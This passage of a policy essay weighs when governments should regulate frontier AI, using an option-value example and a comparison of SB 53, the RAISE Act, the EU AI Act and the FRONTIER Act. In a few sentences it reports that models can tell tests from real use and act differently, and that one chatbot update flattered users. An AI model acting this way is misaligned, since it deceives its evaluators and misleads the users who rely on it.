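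This deferral depends on a weaker assumption than iterative deployment does, so the assumption is easier to accept. OpenAI's method works only if the harm first appears on a small scale, while DeepMind's needs only warning signs of a dangerous ability, which laboratory tests can detect without hurting anyone. The Hugging Face breach shows that even such testing requires a laboratory that can contain what it tests.

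The two companies' positions are also more similar than their slogans suggest. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and proposed testing dangerous behaviour in secure settings when it cannot be observed in the real world. The companies differ on how much a developer can expect to learn by releasing a model.

How long developers can safely defer a risk depends on how much warning they get. AISI's hacking tests moved from The Last Ones to Zero Energy in eight months. A developer that in April 2026 had put off preparing for attacks on hardened networks would have had until December at the latest to prepare. That may be enough time to improve a monitoring system, but most legislatures need longer to pass a law. DeepMind also decides for itself which risks to defer and when to stop deferring them. A regulator could ask every developer to list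 the risks it is deferring and the test result that would end each deferral. The regulator would then have some evidence about severe harms before they occurred.

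## Ignorance and entrenchment at the same time

Deferring action on a risk makes sense if waiting brings knowledge and a remedy is still practical by then. People who put frontier AI in the "both problems at once" cell of the grid doubt that either condition holds. They think that nobody understands its effects well and that it is already hard to change. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't describe this state, because in his account society can easily change a technology early on and understands its effects later.

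For CFCs, this state ended once scientists had identified the harm to the ozone layer. Frontier AI could stay in it much longer, because the effects of each new generation of capabilities are again hard to predict, while most of the entrenchment that makes the technology hard to control carries over.

### Why wide use has not removed the ignorance

More than a billion people use AI, yet its effects are still unclear. The fullest account of why is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. The report makes no policy recommendations.

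General-purpose models are hard to test partly because their uses are open-ended. A crash-test engineer knows roughly what a car will hit, but the same AI model may draft a letter, advise a patient and write malware on the same day, and nobody can list all the situations to test. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as before on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

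Researchers also often can't trace how a model gets from a particular input to its output, so they have little basis for predicting how it will behave in cases they haven't tried. Tests can mislead them too, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

Developers know more than outsiders do, but they keep much of it private, including their training data, safety problems and internal test results. They have some good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. But disclosure seems to be getting worse. The average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 over its last two editions, according to the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor 2026, *Frontier Lag*).

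Outsiders can run their own studies, but newer models come out before many of those studies are finished. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine. In early 2023, the newest model a study named had been released an average of about four months before the study was published. By the second quarter of 2026, the average was about eighteen months. Only 2.5% of the publications were randomised, controlled or prospective studies, the kinds that best show what happens to patients. Among the studies that collected new data, the typical randomised trial was the most out of date, with a model released 21 months before publication.

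Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that much of the lag in randomised trials of AI comes from the choice of models, not just the slowness of careful research. About 62% of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of models still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Researchers could therefore reduce much of the lag by choosing newer models, or by designing trials so that they can swap in a new model partway through.

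Gringras and Salahshoor found a similar gap across medicine, law, coding, education and science. The typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time of testing, and the gap was growing. About half of the papers' summaries still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model in the publications it audited was typically about nine months old, but it warns against treating journal evidence as generally obsolete. A study of how doctors come to over-trust a confident AI model, for example, may still hold after that model has been replaced.

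### When dependence spoils the experiment

In these cases people are ignorant and dependent for separate reasons. An experiment by the research group METR (2026) shows how dependence can itself cause ignorance. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. In August it began a new experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

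By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. More of them refused to join the experiment, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helped most. The returning programmers appeared to be 18% faster with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR called the result an unreliable signal.

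METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The programmers were not entrenched in the sense of being unable to work without AI, but they developed a strong preference for it within months, and that was enough to ruin the comparison. Measuring what AI does to people usually requires some people who don't use it. If every school in a country adopted AI tutors in the same year, the education ministry would find it very hard to learn how the tutors had affected children's reading. Dependence on a technology can therefore make its effects hard to measure well before people become unable to give it up.

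The combined position fits some harms better than others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses robust, while evidence on risks from future abilities comes mostly from models, theory and laboratory studies. The position fits best where effects are gradual and spread across many institutions, as with employment. In the evidence up to December 2025, AI had no visible effect on total employment, but there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. Economists disagreed about what would follow. If employers do stop training beginners, the shortage of experienced staff may take years to show, and training replacements may take years more.

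### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help governments with the evidence dilemma, in which early measures may be ineffective or harmful and waiting may leave society exposed. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), attributed the dilemma to the pace of AI, which allows some risks to emerge in leaps. Its example was student cheating, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. It also warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible", in a passage that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes in full.

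The evidence dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's, in which waiting makes the remedy harder to apply. It adds the risk that harm occurs before anyone acts, even if the remedy is still easy. For example, a developer may be able to withdraw a model within hours, but that would not undo a crime already committed with it.

The 2026 edition groups its explanations under four headings. Gaps in scientific understanding and developers' private information create the dilemma. Market failures and weak institutions make it worse, because they continue even when evidence exists. A company doesn't pay for most of the damage its model does to third parties, and it may lose customers to a rival if it delays a release for more tests. Legislatures take years to pass major laws, while the best models improve month by month.

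In the report's account, entrenchment arises because applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models. A single fault can spread through all these applications, and repairing it after deployment disrupts the organisations that use them. The Department of War's replacement of Claude suggests that a large customer can switch away from a particular model within months. But Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that separately developed models can share weaknesses, in which case changing supplier would not remove the fault.

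Rules can become entrenched too, so a government that regulates early risks a mistake that is hard to undo. The 2026 edition warns that acting too early can lock in ineffective measures, and Google DeepMind accepts in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about delay. They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect because by 1965 scientists had already shown that smoking causes lung cancer, while for many AI risks nobody has comparable evidence. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to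 help produce that evidence by helping people identify and study the risks.

### Option value, with an invented example

Economists use option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, to compare acting with waiting. All the numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a government can act now at a cost of 10 and so prevent a harm that would cost 200. The chance that the harm is real is 10%. If the government waits and the harm is not real, it pays nothing. If the harm is real, there is a chance *q* that evidence arrives in time, and the government then controls the harm at a later cost *L*. Otherwise it suffers the full 200. The expected cost of waiting is:

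0.1 × [*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × 200]

If evidence were certain to arrive in time and late control still cost 10, waiting would cost 1 on average, because the government would pay for control only in the one case in ten where it was needed. Keeping the choice open would therefore be worth 9. Ignorance reduces this value by lowering *q*, and entrenchment reduces it by raising *L*.

| Position | *q* | *L* | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice, if acting now costs 10 |
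|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Iterative deployment works" | 0.9 | 15 | 3.35 | Wait |
| "Already late" | 0.9 | 60 | 7.4 | Wait |
| "Still early" | 0.4 | 15 | 12.6 | Act now |
| "Both problems at once" | 0.4 | 60 | 14.4 | Act now |

In the "already late" row, waiting costs less on average than acting now, even though entrenchment is usually a reason to act early. The government incurs the high cost of 60 only if the harm turns out to be real, whereas acting now costs 10 every time. The row only loosely represents the view that it is already late. People who hold that view believe that the important harms are visible, so they would put the chance that the harm is real far above 10%. At 20%, waiting would cost 14.8, more than acting now.

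The "still early" row goes against a common argument for waiting, that AI is young and governments can easily change it later. In the example, a cheap remedy doesn't make waiting the better choice when evidence will probably come too late. Throughout the table, when the evidence arrives matters more than the price of the remedy, because the harm, at 200, is much larger than either price. Raising *L* from 15 to 60 adds at most about 4 to the cost of waiting, while lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.4 adds at least 7. For a smaller harm, entrenchment would matter relatively more.

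Each input is open to dispute, and modest changes reverse the answer. With *L* at 60, waiting has the lower expected loss only if the chance of timely evidence is above about 71%. Nobody can measure that chance for frontier AI. Someone might set it high because OpenAI reversed its flattering update in five days, or low because news of the Medicare breach took three months to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Two people could also agree that AI is poorly understood and hard to change, and still disagree about what to do. If one thinks the chance of harm is 5%, waiting has an expected loss of 7.2 and that person should wait.

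The example also assumes that acting now works, but an early law may miss its target, as the evidence dilemma implies. In the "both problems at once" row, a law that fails would leave the government with the same expected cost of 14.4 as if it had waited. Acting now is then worth its cost of 10 only if the law has more than about a 69% chance of working. That seems achievable for a narrow rule against a well-understood danger, but it is optimistic for a general law about abilities that no model yet has.

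### Paying to learn

A government can also try to get better evidence. Suppose a reporting rule costs 2 and raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.9. With *L* at 60, the rule lowers the expected cost of waiting from 14.4 to 9.4, including the cost of the rule itself, which is only slightly better than acting now. If the rule raised *q* only to 0.8, the total would be 10.8, and acting now would be better. So the case for a reporting rule depends on how much it would improve the timing of the evidence, which is hard to know before trying it.

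Companies face a similar choice about when to adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares a firm that installs AI throughout its business at once, one that waits, and one that pays for a small trial. The trial is worthwhile only if it changes what the firm can do when it makes its main decision. By the same reasoning, reports that nobody reads or acts on would not change *q*. Australia's officials, for instance, were slow to pass on OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach.

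The example leaves out that people learn about a technology partly by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes this in a mathematical model, where a company learns about its technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. Expanding is risky because in the model nobody can scale the technology back down, while waiting delays the benefits. The company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it tends to expand too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

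The result still holds if a company expands more slowly than the cap allows, because restraint now keeps open the choice of stopping later. A speed limit also gives governments an option between a full law today and nothing. But the model assumes that a regulator can see how far the technology has grown and can enforce the cap, which governments couldn't reliably do for AI agents working inside OpenAI. It also treats all expansion as permanent. That is true of published weights, but OpenAI has withdrawn models from hundreds of millions of users.

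Climate economics reaches a similar conclusion about speed. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. Frontier AI changes fast and much of the research on it lags further behind each year, so by this comparison it is closer to the second case, at least for harms that a developer can't quickly reverse.

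### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a strategy for governments that accept they know little. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
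2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock advise against choosing detailed rules yet because of their second assumption. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and regulations are hard to change once they exist. As an example, they cite a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made largely obsolete almost at once. They still want governments to prepare now because of their fourth assumption. A government that starts hiring experts and setting up secure testing only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion.

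Their proposals include reporting and transparency duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better pay for technical staff and help for companies to protect their model weights. They would also let agencies update legal definitions. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had SB 1047 become law, an agency with the power to update definitions could have revised the threshold without new legislation.

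In the terms of the example, these measures are meant to raise *q* and, by making the government more competent, to lower *L*. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be negligible. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, but they think "almost unlimited" public spending would be justified, along with a great deal of political effort, because even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could be worth it if it slightly improved such a large transition.

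That reasoning would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping, so it gives a government no basis for choosing which to fund first. Governments also face a shortage of AI experts. Companies can pay these experts many times what governments do, and each one a government hires leaves some other job, perhaps in a company's safety team. The argument also depends heavily on the first assumption. Someone who expects AI's effects to take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could support a modest testing agency but would have no reason to spend without limit.

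Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that capacity invites intervention, since regulators may start to see problems that suit their powers. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the proposed powers are for gathering information, not giving orders. This is a fair answer as far as the formal powers go. But an agency that finds a danger will come under pressure to act on it, and its budget may depend on people continuing to believe in the danger. Officials who rely on companies for access to models, and perhaps for their next job, may instead be too lenient.

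With the invented numbers, the reporting rule saves 5 compared with simply waiting. But if it also leads the government to impose the late remedy, at a cost of 60, in more than about 9% of the cases where the harm is not real, the rule costs more than it saves. Better information is therefore valuable only if the people who receive it can avoid acting on most false alarms.

Two further objections are that the public has less say over agencies than over legislatures, though agencies can update rules faster, and that a government might turn its new capacity against its opponents. Because of the second risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract. They admit that a government might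 need to do the same things in a real emergency. To limit one kind of abuse, they suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

Winter and Bullock's strategy deals better with ignorance than with entrenchment. A government with excellent staff and full reports might learn in 2030 that hospitals had lost the skills to work without a faulty model, and it would still have to pay for retraining. To keep *L* down, it would have to prevent some of that dependence, for example by requiring hospitals to practise working without AI, which is the kind of substantive rule Winter and Bullock want to postpone.

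### No warning at the point of no return

Building capacity first also depends on governments noticing when they need to use it. Barnett, who described how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that no clear signal will show when that happens. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Developers don't know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and nobody can reliably measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments may discover the threshold only after they have crossed it, so he recommends acting early.

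In the example, crossing the threshold means that late control no longer works, so *L* is as high as the harm. Waiting then costs 20 whatever the value of *q*, because timely evidence doesn't help if no action is effective. A reporting rule would add its cost of 2 and save nothing. This is why Barnett combines his proposals for gathering information with his measures on chips, so that late control would still be possible. He wants governments to make developers report their models' abilities, and perhaps to station permanent inspectors with developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants.

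However, an invisible threshold is an awkward basis for policy because nobody can show that it is near. Someone could have made the same argument in 2020, or could say now that the threshold has already passed. The argument therefore supports cheap precautions well, and Barnett says that his would cost relatively little. Before taking expensive measures, a government would need a separate reason to think that the threshold is close. Barnett's reasons include chip smuggling, published research on training models across many small sites, and companies' race to automate AI research. Governments can at least watch these trends, even if they can't tell which shipment of chips or which new model would be decisive.

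## Early-window arguments for frontier AI laws

Barnett's argument for cheap early precautions depends on a threshold that nobody can see. Lawmakers who want rules for frontier AI now usually make a simpler argument:

1. Early choices about a technology persist.
2. Some of its harms may be irreversible.
3. Acting now costs little compared with acting later.
4. So legislatures should act now.

The argument also needs the premise that a law passed now would affect the choices that persist. A law that requires companies to continue their current practices may cost little only because it barely changes what they do. The first premise also applies to laws, since a badly chosen definition may be as hard to change as a badly designed machine.

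### California's report and the insecure internet

The fullest official version of the argument is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead the work, and they published it in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill. One of its eight principles is that early design choices matter because they create "enduring path dependencies", with the internet as the main example.

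The US Department of Defense built the early network for a small community of people who trusted one another, and researchers soon saw the weakness in this. A 1976 article reported 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and said that most operating systems were so disordered that securing them was very difficult. Policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the underlying structure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the network passed into commercial use with its weaknesses still in place. The working group concludes that the flaws had by then become locked in, and warns that "policy windows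 do not remain open indefinitely".

The policy window the working group describes here is mostly the early window. Nothing in the story suggests that politicians of the 1970s were ready to act and then lost interest. The network was easier to change before it grew.

### Whether the internet is a good comparison

The internet's history is weaker support for the first premise than the working group suggests. Morris's program got in through faults in particular software and through weak passwords, which administrators could fix without redesigning the network. Engineers also later added security to the original design. Browsers could encrypt web traffic from the mid-1990s, although it took more than twenty years for half of all page loads to be encrypted. This illustrates Collingridge's "costly and slow" well, but it isn't irreversible lock-in.

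The working group's estimate of the damage is also shaky. It puts the cost of the missed opportunity at millions of dollars a year, then consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be more than $250 billion for the United States. Neither figure separates losses that a better early design would have prevented from losses caused by ordinary fraud.

A more important difference is that computers on a network have to follow the same conventions, so nobody could improve the internet's basic design alone. Typewriter makers and typists similarly depended on what the others had learned. Frontier models can mostly be changed independently. OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o without asking Google, and the Department of War could replace Claude without anyone else replacing it. The comparison with the internet fits better where AI agents from different companies work with one another or with the same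 outside services, because those connections need shared conventions. The working group advises governments to expect that systems now operating separately will start to interact across networks.

It also gives two reasons why AI is easier to control than the internet was. Developers can test models in isolation, and they have more control over deployment. The first reason has looked weaker since the Hugging Face breach than it did in June 2025.

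Finally, the US government paid for the early internet, so it could have asked for a more secure design without passing a law. Private companies build frontier AI, though governments can still use their purchasing power, as the Department of War did against Anthropic. But a government that wants a safer design from the whole industry would probably have to legislate. The internet case therefore shows that a known weakness can become expensive to fix. It is much weaker evidence about whether a legislature could have written a good law in 1976, when legislators would probably have had mainframe computers in mind.

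### What SB 53 says about itself

SB 53 is the law most closely connected with the working group's advice. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces its text in *California SB 53* (2025). SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time it releases such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to use a model internally.

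The company writes the framework, and the law requires the company to follow it. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California therefore enforces companies' own promises and sets no safety standard that models must meet.

The legislature opened the law with sixteen findings that explain why it acted. Five of them repeat, almost word for word, the working group's principles on balancing benefits against risks, aligning incentives, transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The findings omit the principle about early design choices, and none mentions path dependence or a closing window. The legislature instead wanted the government to learn promptly about dangerous capabilities, and it thought voluntary reports were too inconsistent for that.

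One finding in SB 53 even suggests that lawmakers did not expect the window to close soon. It states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become catastrophically dangerous in future, and that more legislation "may be needed at that time". SB 53 endorses the working group's principles in general terms, so the early-window argument may have influenced it. But its stated case is about the information problem, and would be just as strong if AI were easy to change at any time.

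### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act uses a figure of 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

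That pattern supports the third premise but weakens the argument as a whole. If companies already publish safety frameworks, requiring them adds little burden. But the point of acting in the early window is to redirect a technology while that is still easy, and a law that copies existing practice mainly stops companies from abandoning it. That has some value in a race, where each company has a reason to drop precautions that slow it down.

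The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 every developer of a general-purpose model has had to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that break these rules and ask them to withdraw a model.

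Eguiluz and colleagues argue that the Act came early enough to prevent harm. Their argument holds better for the Act's rules on uses than for its rules on models, which were early for GPT-6 but late for ChatGPT.

### The FRONTIER Act and two kinds of window

Members of the US Congress make the early-window argument most openly. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a statement from Trahan's office, quotes one of them, Scott Peters, as saying that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" and that Congress should act "before this technology outruns us". Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had admitted two days earlier.

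The bill, as introduced, divides developers into three tiers. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the duties:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit |
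| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The outside bodies would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. A body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. These rules would set a defined process for the kind of intervention that Parekh says the government made in June.

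The FRONTIER Act is stronger than California's SB 53 and does more to address irreversible harm. SB 53 requires companies to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to report any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would have been much harder to leave unreported under these rules. However, the Act's emergency power to suspend a release would not affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

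Peters's remark can refer to either kind of window. If he meant the early window, the evidence in earlier sections is mixed, because models remain easy to change while chips and dependence on AI are becoming harder to change. If he meant the policy window, events soon proved him right. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that a fellow sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September with new language on containing models. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately. The same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the window before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy told them that an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the weeks after.

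The elections closed that window. The technology played no part, because a model was no harder to retrain in October than in July. Trahan gave a different reason for speed in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, saying that Congress needed to act "before the next major incident". That argument is about preventing harm and would hold even if AI never became entrenched.

### Early federal law and the tobacco precedent

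The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as targets. States could still protect children, set terms for their own purchases and regulate how people use AI. The sponsors want one national standard instead of fifty state ones, which would spare companies some duplication.

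The California working group's account of tobacco regulation gives a reason for caution. After the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, South Dakota considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets. Tobacco companies lobbied for something milder, and the federal rule of 1966 required a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The working group writes that this weaker federal regulation displaced stronger efforts by states. The states did not win their settlement with the four largest companies until 1998.

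In the tobacco case, then, the early choice that persisted was a law. The comparison is limited, because the FRONTIER Act requires more of companies than the state laws it would replace, whereas the 1966 label was weaker than South Dakota's. But a bill that is strong in 2027 may be weak by 2032, and states could not add to it then. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, and any further step would depend on Congress, which had already struggled to take this one.

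### Which risks lawmakers can know about early

An early law need not be guesswork if the harms it addresses can be foreseen. The working group argues that evidence of harm can exist before the harm happens. It points out that people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, and that ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

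Both examples come from areas where the physics was well understood, whereas the working group itself says that the science behind modern AI is immature and lacks rigorous evaluation methods. The warnings AI developers gave about their own models are a closer comparison. In spring 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for hacking, and thought a later version might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. Google had identified the right danger, and legislators who took the warning seriously in 2025 would have had a year's notice. No comparable public test exists for the biological warning, so its accuracy is harder to judge.

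Commercial incentives can also help people anticipate AI's risks. The essay *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* argues that the technology's path is hard to predict, but that the incentives of the companies that control it are much easier to predict. One would expect faults like OpenAI's update that made its chatbot flatter users from this reasoning. A company that earns money when people return to its chatbot, and trains the chatbot on their approval, has a standing reason to make it agreeable, which people could foresee without knowing how a neural network works.

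This is a good reply to the claim that early lawmakers cannot foresee harms, but it supports different laws from the ones American lawmakers have written. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophes caused by a single incident, so flattery that slowly damages the judgement of millions of users would not count. To address harms that can be predicted from companies' incentives, a law would have to require companies to disclose what they reward their models for, or restrict some ways of making money from them. Such rules would cost companies more than publishing a framework does, so the third premise would be harder to defend.

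### The objection that early laws fix on today's technique

The strongest objection to legislating early is that lawmakers can describe a young technology only as it is, and the description then goes out of date. The clearest example is training compute, which all four texts use to identify the models that matter.

If a developer had 10,000 chips, each carrying out 500 trillion useful operations a second, it would take about 23 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 230 days to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. The main attraction of measuring computing power is that a developer knows roughly how much it plans to use before it starts, though it can't know in advance what the finished model will be able to do.

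The weakness is that the relation between computing power and ability keeps changing. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the figures and that algorithmic progress had contributed most to recent gains in ability.

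A shift in Anthropic's effort from pretraining to later stages doesn't explain this, because the laws count those stages too. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and other significant changes to the original training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Anthropic researcher clarified that Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post pointed out that Kaplan said only "most," so the company's largest models may have used more.

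| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Later training | Counts, along with the computing used to generate training data | Counts | Counts |
| Computing used to answer users | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, up or down | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
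| Models below the threshold | The Commission can add them one by one | Not covered | Not covered |

Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the law only encourages it to report safety incidents involving such a model. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the threshold, but the main duties apply only to models above it. Within a year of the law coming into force, those duties did not cover most of the new models of one leading developer. A model that used a third of SB 53's threshold would still use more than three times the European threshold.

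A fixed threshold also gets weaker each year as algorithms improve. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett collected, a factor of three a year, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The earlier model would be just inside the American rules, while the later one would be outside them and barely inside the European ones.

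The history of the 10²⁶-operation threshold suggests that such choices persist. President Biden used it in an executive order on AI in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and China's draft export controls all use the same number. The FRONTIER Act also copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. Legislators have good reason to copy one another, since a shared definition saves companies trouble, but copying also makes a poor definition harder to correct.

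### Thresholds that can move

Defenders of early laws can reply that a numerical threshold is easy to change, provided the law gives someone the power to change it. The EU's method is the most flexible because the Commission can adjust its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also include a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

SB 53 is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Kaplan's disclosure came four weeks before the first deadline. The department has to consider whether developers could tell in advance if they were covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders could verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's figures.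 Any change would still need to pass the legislature.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an under secretary of commerce review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms, but the official could only raise it. That made sense when lawmakers worried that ordinary models would soon cross the threshold and bring small companies under rules meant for the largest. Kaplan's statement points to the opposite risk, that very capable models will fall below it. Under the July draft, addressing that risk would take another act of Congress.

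Lawmakers could also choose a measure that adjusts automatically as models improve. China's draft does this by covering any model that ranks among the world's ten best. But a developer can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify, and somebody has to run the ranking. Kaplan discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November as a basis for limits that companies would adopt voluntarily. Kaplan finds it very useful in research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a law based on it would again describe only one stage of the technique, and two models with the same loss could differ greatly by the time customers used them.

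### Rules for companies instead of models

Another reply is to regulate the companies most likely to build dangerous models instead of trying to define those models. Accountants can measure a company's revenue and spending, and these measures remain meaningful when training methods change. A rule for companies could also cover everything that happens inside them, including agents that never go on sale, which matters because the breaches of June and July 2026 involved internal work. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that tying its duties to research spending also spares start-ups.

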